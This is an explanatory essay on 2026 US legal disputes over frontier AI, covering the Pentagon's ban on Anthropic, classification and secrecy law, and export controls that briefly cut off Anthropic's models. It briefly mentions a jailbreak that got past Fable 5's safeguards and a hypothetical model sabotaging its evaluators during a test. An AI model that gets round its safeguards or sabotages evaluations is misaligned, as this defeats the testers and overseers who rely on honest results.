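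Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. His formal decision on 3 March rested on a four-page memo, dated 2 March, from Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the negotiations. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

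Hegseth had invoked two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The older statute lets the department exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert its systems. Lin blocked the designation under that statute in March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

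The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic lost under this statute in April, when the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation while the country was fighting Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI in wartime.

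On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority also disagreed with Lin about the motive, finding that Anthropic's refusal of the contract had caused the ban, regardless of what the company had said in public.

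Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so requires underhanded conduct. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that, under the majority's reading, a company that can cut off customers who don't pay, or that sends out software updates, might also count as a supply chain risk. This is a serious objection, because a definition that fits almost every software supplier lets the secretary choose whom to exclude.

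Both rulings stand for now because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the rest of the government may use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

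### Who should decide how a model is used

The government's case starts from the chain of command. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. The case is also practical. Michael told the court that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two limits if the department phoned in real time, and no commander wants to call a supplier in the middle of a battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, grants that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to one that stays on as an essential supplier while reserving control over lawful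 military uses.

Anthropic answered that it had never objected to a particular operation and accepted that the military makes military decisions. It said it based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations later told the appeals court that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a ban. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes their filing.

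The facts undercut part of the government's case. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the company gave evidence that it had no way to do so, and the government did not rebut it. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might build hidden restrictions into a model before delivering it. That is possible, and testing cannot cover every situation in which a restriction might take effect. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model, and the Pentagon tests each version before using it, so the remaining objection was distrust of Anthropic itself.

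Michael has since described the quarrel more broadly, saying on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If they did, the talks did not break down over those limits, because the court record names only two that Anthropic insisted on keeping, and neither is one of these.

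Nobody in the case disputes that the Pentagon may buy from someone else. The harder problem is that if every capable supplier accepts "all lawful uses", the law is the only limit left. As Amodei points out, the government can buy information about Americans, such as records of where their phones have been, and AI could combine millions of these records into detailed profiles. Congress should decide whether to allow that, because unlike Anthropic it answers to voters and can bind the Pentagon. Until it does, a supplier's terms are a poor substitute for a law. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, so it would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

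### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June, while both lawsuits were pending, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which makes the Pentagon's position policy for the military and the intelligence agencies. Contracts must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system these agencies rely on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies.

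The agencies must also test the systems for security and reliability, and find places where AI would help them. According to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*, the memorandum gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could quickly take on advanced models from several suppliers, and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The White House said the Biden policy that the memorandum replaced had left the military dependent on a single supplier.

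The memorandum also forbids these agencies from using AI to censor free speech or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This wording does not cover lawful mass surveillance, the issue over which Anthropic refused to sign. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, calls the memorandum's commitments to constitutional rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

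The rule against outside control is easier to defend. An army should not depend on software that a supplier can switch off, and Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon seems to have met that standard already. The rule on patterns of conduct is much vaguer. It is unclear whether the rule covers a company that publicly criticises a military use of AI but keeps to its contract.

### Arranging access before an emergency

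Supporters of early access say that a government cannot arrange it once an emergency has begun. The Hugging Face attack lasted a weekend, while Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months. Changing suppliers is also slow. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude even though it had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, and it reportedly used the model in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Officials who start learning about a model in a crisis may also find that the attackers are using its successor. According to R&D World, one tracker put the median gap between a leading company's major releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023.

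Mythos Preview is evidence that a willing company can open an account in days, even for a government it is suing. In April the government was trying to drive Anthropic out of federal work. Even so, the company had briefed senior officials before letting outsiders use the model, and according to news reports from about the middle of the month, the NSA and NASA were beginning to deploy it. But officials can't improvise cleared staff, secure computers or evaluators who know how to test a model.

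The argument supports standing agreements under which companies report on their models and the government tests them, including with the safeguards off. It gives much less support to the government holding the weights of every leading model, or having a permanent right to direct how companies' models are used. In an emergency, the government could issue a compulsory order for a model that already exists, and an agency that had tested the model would know what to order.

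The record is mixed on the usual objection, that standing access becomes permanent. Biden's reporting duty had no end date but still ended with one signature, because it depended on an executive order. A president acting alone can abolish access created this way, even if the country needs it. The Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic show a different danger, that the government's demands grow. The department worked under the company's limits for about two years without calling them a risk, and then wanted them gone within three days of a meeting. By then Claude was part of its classified work, and both sides had more to lose from a break.

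An expiry date would limit how long access lasts, but not how much the government demands in the meantime. To limit those demands, the agreement would have to state which degree of access it grants and require the company's fresh consent, or a new law, for anything beyond it. Testers from CAISI could then examine a model for years without the Pentagon acquiring any right to run it. The terms would also have to be public so that legislators would know about any expansion and could object to it.

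## State secrecy: its kinds and its legal limits

State secrecy is a government's deliberate concealment of information from people other than the officials who hold it. For example, a government can publish the terms of a testing agreement but conceal the results. Governments usually keep secrets to guard against foreign spies, but secrecy also keeps information from citizens, legislators, judges and officials in other agencies.

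### State secrets and company secrets

A trade secret, such as a company's method for training its models, is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The law punishes theft of a trade secret, but anyone may discover it honestly. Dreyfuss (2024), in *Trade Secrets and Deep Secrets*, notes that the owner loses exclusivity when someone else invents the same thing independently or reverse engineers it, by taking a product apart to see how it works.

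An agency that tests a company's model may also promise not to pass on what it learns. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attaches "nondisclosure requirements" to the government's early access to new models. Such a promise protects the company, so the company can release the agency from it, whereas only the government can lift state secrecy.

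A single test result can fall under all of these rules. Suppose government testers find a jailbreak in an unreleased model. The company may regard the details as a trade secret, the testers have promised not to disclose them, and the NSA may want the result classified. If the company lets the testers warn its customers, trade secrecy and the testers' promise no longer prevent the warning, but classification still could. Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a House subcommittee in June that merging company and government secrecy puts AI systems beyond the reach of plaintiffs and independent auditors. His main concern was surveillance, but people harmed by an unsafe model would face the same problem.

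### Deep and shallow secrets

A secret is shallow when outsiders know that officials are withholding something but not what it is, and deep when outsiders don't know that anything is being withheld. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction in 1988 for private dealings such as contracts, and Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, applied it in detail to governments. His example is an agency that holds photographs of detainee abuse. If the public knows that the photographs exist, people can demand them, sue for them or vote against the officials who refuse, but none of this can happen if nobody outside the agency suspects that they exist.

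The threshold for a covered frontier model is a shallow secret, because the executive order that provides for it is public. Members of Congress can therefore ask for a briefing, and the framework has already prompted a lawsuit. If an unreleased model sabotaged its evaluators' work during a test, and neither the test nor its result ever became known, that would be a deep secret. CAISI made its unpublished results shallower secrets when it announced how many evaluations it had completed, because outsiders now know roughly what to ask for.

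Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, measured by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. To show why the sorts of people matter, he imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. CIA officers who know of the plot are likely to share a background and a habit of silence. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers might stop it, because their job is to enforce the law. Similarly, twenty NSA officers are less likely to challenge a badly designed AI test than a group of ten officers and ten civilian scientists.

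As Pozen admits, almost no secret is deep by this measure if it is described generally enough. Everyone knows that the government tests AI models, for example, so an official could argue that no particular test can take the public by surprise. Pozen offers no complete answer, but he suggests asking whether people had enough notice to look for the specific thing that officials withheld.

He concludes that deep secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones. But the law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon points out that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal government conduct. For instance, people may know that a classified threshold exists without knowing whether the NSA applies it equally to a company that the President likes and one that he is fighting in court.

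### How classification works

Presidents, not Congress, have written most of the rules on classified information. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), signed by President Obama, contains the current rules. President Trump has not replaced it, and the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification, reported to him under it in August 2025 in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). He could rewrite the order without a vote in Congress.

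Under the order, only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority may classify information for the first time. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control, and it must fall into one of eight categories. Those most relevant to AI are scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems and infrastructure.

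Finally, the official must decide that disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. Information is classified as "confidential" if disclosure could be expected to cause damage, "secret" if the damage would be serious, and "top secret" if it would be exceptionally grave. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified.

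The official also sets a date or event that will end the secrecy. If no earlier date or event is suitable, the default is ten years, and the usual maximum is 25. Ten years is far too long for most information about what an AI model can do, since much weaker and cheaper models may be able to do the same things within one or two years. An official who classified a list of software flaws could instead, for example, end the secrecy when the last flaw has a patch.

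Most classified documents come from people who never make this judgement. Anyone who copies or summarises classified material must carry its markings over to the new document. The order calls this derivative classification. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, officials made 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. A single decision to classify the AI benchmark can therefore make every report that draws on it classified too.

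The order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Whether an official breaks this rule depends on motive. A memo showing that the NSA had missed a dangerous model would embarrass the agency, but it might also help a foreign intelligence service. An official who classified the memo to keep it from that service would comply with the rule, even if they were also relieved to avoid the embarrassment.

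Enforcement is mostly up to the executive. People who already hold the information may challenge its classification, and officials who knowingly misuse their power to classify can lose that power. But the order gives nobody a right to sue over a breach. An outsider can ask for a declassification review if she knows which information to ask about.

Officials admit the classification system works badly. In October 2026 the deputy head of the Pentagon, Steve Feinberg, wrote that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications" and ordered a trial of AI tools to help with classification, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The Public Interest Declassification Board complains in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that the government still withholds interviews and an intelligence summary from the commission that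 investigated the September 11 attacks, against the commission's wishes. Guariglia and the Knight First Amendment Institute want Congress to write the rules itself, as a bipartisan commission recommended in 1997.

### Can the government classify a company's own finding?

Suppose a developer discovers that its model can break into hospital networks. It did the work with its own staff and computers, without a government contract. Officials can't classify the finding under Executive Order 13526, however dangerous it is, because the government neither owns nor controls it. The company can publish the finding, although other laws, such as export controls, may limit the technical details it can share with foreigners.

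If the NSA then runs the same test and gets the same result, it can classify its own report, but the company remains free to publish its version. Publication would not automatically declassify the NSA's report, so officials might refuse to discuss a fact already reported in the news.

If the company did the work under a Pentagon contract, however, the finding counts as information produced for the government. An employee who believes it needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

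The hardest case is when a company voluntarily sends its finding to a government tester. The government controls the copy it receives and can probably classify it. Receiving a copy probably does not give the government control of the original in the company's files, but a testing agreement with broad enough terms might.

Executive Order 14409 also lets the agencies share their classified assessments with developers. A company's cleared staff could then know from their own tests that the model can attack hospitals, and from the NSA that it has crossed the threshold. They could discuss the first fact but not the second, and cautious lawyers might advise them to discuss neither.

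### Private knowledge and nuclear weapons

Two older laws let the government impose secrecy on knowledge that it did not produce. The stronger is the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. It defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special materials they need, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except for what officials have declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the start, without anyone having to mark it as classified or foresee any damage. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that a physicist's new idea about bomb design is secret whether she works for the government, a company or a university.

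The government tested this power in court in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked from unclassified publications and interviews. The government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, to stop publication, and he did, reasoning that free speech is worth little to people who have died in a nuclear war. While the magazine appealed, another newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case.

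*United States v. The Progressive* is the only case in which a court has squarely considered whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. The injunction against publication also failed in practice, because a patient outsider could assemble the secret from public information.

### The Invention Secrecy Act

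The second law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, covers inventions. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency head thinks publication might harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years, while one who obeys can claim compensation.

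An order lasts for a year, and the office can renew it as often as an agency asks. About 6,000 were in force in the early 2020s, most of them renewed from earlier years. The Act also provides for orders to continue through a declared national emergency and for six months afterwards. If a president invoked that clause in an emergency as long as the one over Iran, which began in 1979, an order could stay in force for decades.

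Academics have come under the Act too. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for a device that encrypted data. He and his university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within months. But the Act would cover little AI research, because it applies only to people who seek a patent. A developer that keeps its training method as a trade secret, or publishes it in an online paper, avoids the process.

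### Proposals to classify AI research

No American law makes AI research secret from the moment it is created. Mark and Scher, who work on the risks of advanced AI, examine what such a law would need. They imagine Congress letting certain agencies classify kinds of AI research wherever people do it. Publishing that research would carry the same penalties as leaking other secrets. The law would aim to keep dangerous methods from criminals and rival states, and to prevent the development of AI that humans can't control. Mark and Scher compare computer chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science.

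The history of the atomic bomb offers some support. In 1940, physicists in America withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists mismeasured graphite and turned to heavy water, which they could never get in sufficient quantity, according to a history that Mark and Scher quote. But the physicists in America kept this secret voluntarily, before any law required it, and they knew which single result mattered. In AI, thousands of people publish small improvements, and it is often unclear for months which ones matter.

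Mark and Scher argue that a president could not create this scheme alone. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. Congress would also have to exempt the scheme from ordinary procedure. An agency needs approvals to collect information from ten or more companies, and these alone can take up to 208 days, more than four times the median gap between a leading company's major releases in 2026.

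The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle. An order not to publish is a "prior restraint", which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from printing its own classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost. The test that emerged from that case is whether publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher concede that speculative AI risks may not meet it. They wrote in September 2025 that AI's destructive power had not yet been demonstrated, as the atomic bomb's had.

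The evidence has become stronger since then. The government could now cite Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face to show a judge that AI models find and exploit real software flaws. That would help it block an article explaining how to use an unpatched flaw in hospital software. It would help much less against a paper on a better way to train models, because a reader would still need chips, data, skilled staff and the intention to do harm, and the damage would be neither immediate nor certain.

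The form of the information also matters. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. The courts that heard his case treated source code, which people read and discuss, as speech. Although their rulings don't bind other courts, Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but probably not weights, which are instructions to a machine.

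They therefore think that a licensing system for releasing models has better prospects than classified research, if it has clear standards, quick decisions and court review. They also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid teaching peaceful dispute resolution to listed terrorist groups, without proof that any attack was imminent. Their distinction is sensible because withholding the weights of a dangerous model leaves scientists free to discuss how it works, while a ban on the research would also silence the people most likely to notice that officials had misjudged the danger.

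### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request records from a federal agency. It does not apply to private companies, so people can use it to request a developer's test results only if an agency has obtained them. Even then, several exemptions may apply.

- **Exemption 1** covers properly classified records, such as the NSA's benchmark. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency may even classify a record after someone has asked for it, if a senior official takes part in the decision on each document.
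- **Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects. Restricted data is one example. Another statute, from 1959, shields the NSA's activities whether or not the records are classified.
- **Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential business information that an agency received from outside the government. In 2019, in a case about food-stamp sales, the Supreme Court ruled that a company need not show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. It is enough that the company keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.
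- **Exemption 5** covers internal advice that precedes a decision, such as a memo recommending that a model count as below the threshold.

A requester is most likely to obtain a civilian tester's own unclassified results. CAISI did not receive its scores from a company, so Exemption 4 fits them poorly unless they would reveal something the developer had supplied in confidence. Another statute may let an agency withhold results for up to five years if they come from a formal joint research agreement with a company. To rely on most exemptions, CAISI would also have to foresee real harm from disclosure, which the Act has required since 2016.

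An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records. The CIA did this in the 1970s when a journalist asked about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the agency had used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Courts accept this "Glomar response" when the existence of records is itself a protected fact. If someone asked whether the NSA had tested a particular model, the agency could use this response to keep them from learning whether there is a secret at all.

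A person whose request is refused can sue, and the judge may read the documents in private. In 1974 Congress let judges check whether a classification is proper, after the Supreme Court had ruled that they had to accept the government's word. Judges still usually defer to officials about what would harm national security.

### The state secrets privilege

The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security, even if the plaintiff loses without it. For example, a hospital harmed in an AI attack might sue the government or one of its contractors and be denied test results showing that officials knew a model was unsafe.

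The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, killing nine of the 13 men aboard. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the official accident report. The Air Force refused, saying disclosure would hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The trial judge then asked to read the report. When the government refused that too, he ruled for the widows.

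The Supreme Court reversed his decision by six votes to three. It held that the head of the department must claim the privilege personally, and that the judge must decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" of exposing military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the further the judge should probe. Because the government had offered to let the surviving crew testify, the majority thought the widows could manage without the report, and upheld the privilege without reading it. Justice Jackson, who had written warily about emergency power in the steel case a year earlier, dissented. The widows later settled for less than the trial judge had awarded them.

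The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found it on the internet. It contained the evidence of negligence that the widows had needed. It showed that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields that its own orders required to prevent engine fires, and that the aircraft had not been safe to fly. It did not explain how the secret equipment worked.

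The families asked the courts to reopen the case, but in *Herring v. United States* (2005) a federal appeals court refused. Courts protect final judgments so that disputes can end, and to overturn one after half a century the families had to prove that the government's lawyers or officials had deliberately deceived the court. The judges found that the Air Force's statements could be read innocently, because officials might have meant that the report would reveal technical details of the B-29 itself, not only of the equipment on board. The families therefore could not prove fraud. The vagueness of the original claim had protected the government from having to show the report to a judge and, later, from having to answer for what was in it.

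## Executive discretion: how the United States controlled model releases in 2026

An official has discretion when she may decide a case as she thinks best, without following published rules or getting another body's consent. A speed limit is a rule that drivers can read on a sign. Police can measure whether a car is breaking it, and a judge can check the measurement. If the sign read "drive at a speed the police approve of", the police would have discretion, drivers would have to guess, and the judge would have almost nothing to check.

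Every government needs some discretion, because rules go out of date and nobody can foresee every case. President Biden's reporting threshold, which was based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, would have missed a small model with exceptional hacking ability. But discretion also lets officials treat similar companies differently, and a company that loses out can't tell whether the reason was a good one. Secrecy makes this worse, because even when officials follow a detailed rule, if only they can read it, everyone else is as uncertain as they would be under a vague one.

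Between June and October 2026, the Trump administration gained, without a new law from Congress, considerable discretion over which frontier models companies release, when and to whom.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Section 3 of the text the White House published gave several agencies 60 days to build two things, one of which was the classified benchmark, with the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models have crossed that threshold. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, but does not need their agreement.

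The other was a voluntary framework for developers. It lets a company ask whether a model it is still building will count as covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and choose with officials the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, and the order does not limit how long the partner stage lasts. A company that cooperates fully could therefore wait much longer than a month before it sells the model to the public.

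The clause on licensing provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing requirement, and section 5 preserves whatever powers other laws already give the agencies. Officials who found a licensing power in another law could therefore use it without breaking the order. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't sue under the order.

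When the order came out, the White House posted that it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would be overreach, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but worried that it was vague about how the NSA's director would pick models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a licensing power from another law.

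### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

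Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. An is-informed letter is a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular product. It takes effect immediately, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not have to publish it or invite comments first. Export controls usually work through published rules, in which BIS lists the goods, software and technical information that need a licence, so exporters can check whether a sale to a given country is covered. Just Security explains that the department has used is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

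Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that until further notice the company needed a licence to provide either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. American export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The letter therefore applied to a customer in Toronto, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

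Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that barring foreign employees might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

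Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he gave no facts to support this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military uses he had in mind. The regulation he cited applies to a short list of countries, but his order covered foreigners of every nationality. Anthropic pieced the rest together from conversations with officials. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and their report had reached the government.

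### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

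Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the software flaws in the demonstration as few, minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass. The company objected that a recall over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied the same standard to everyone.

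Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that three less capable models (its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7) identified the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every model that Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with the company in an open letter to the government.

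Kimi K2.7 is made by Moonshot, a Chinese company, so if Anthropic's comparison is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not deny China's intelligence services any of the abilities described in Amazon's report. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) adds that in such a case the restriction pushes users towards models that no American authority can monitor or switch off.

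The government could still reasonably reply that the comparison covered only what one report had demonstrated. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which, according to Anthropic, finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. One gap in Fable 5's safeguards might have led to others, and if officials had waited for proof, that proof might have been an attack. This argument justifies a short pause in public access to Fable 5. It does little to explain why the order also cut off Mythos 5, which only vetted partners had and which they could use without getting around Fable 5's safeguards.

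Anthropic and the administration were already in court over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, and some people suspected that the order was another punishment. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated it online as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. He didn't issue the order, so his remark is weak evidence of the motive behind it. But the department that issued it never published its reasons, so outsiders had little other evidence.

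### Whether access to a model is an export

No government had applied export controls to the use of an AI model before, and it is doubtful that American law allows it. The Bureau of Industry and Security told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export, as long as no underlying technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

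Fable 5's users never received the model itself, only answers to the requests they sent to Anthropic's computers. The department's best reply is that a foreign competitor could still copy some of the model's abilities from those answers through distillation. Harvard Law Review's essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, yet the export rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

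Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government. He suggested that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. On that theory, a ban on all foreign users would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards were failing, which was the point in dispute. As the Harvard Law Review's essay notes, the letter was about the models and did not mention particular answers.

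No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to cancel the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order lasted 18 days. Trump's tariffs stayed in force long enough for the Supreme Court to strike them down, but an order that lasts less than three weeks can achieve its purpose and end before a judge rules, and the department can still send another.

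### How the order ended

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. Fable 5, the safer model, stayed unavailable to the public, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, for users the government had approved. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that he could change the list at any time. The government did not publish the names or the criteria for choosing them.

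On 30 June the department lifted all the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company committed to giving the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, telling officials promptly about significant jailbreaks, and setting aside staff and computing power for joint research. It was already cooperating with government testers before June, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this it would have offered if its two best products had not been switched off.

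Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, answered questions about the episode at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. He said that an is-informed letter doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, and this one had gone through no interagency review. One department had thus cut hundreds of millions of people off from a commercial product without the review that a single licence application would get.

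Kessler also said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken his concerns to the White House. He said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

The government has not published that evaluation, and Anthropic's account seems to conflict with it. The company says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate. Anthropic does not say when the researchers reached this view, and the company had an interest in reporting it favourably.

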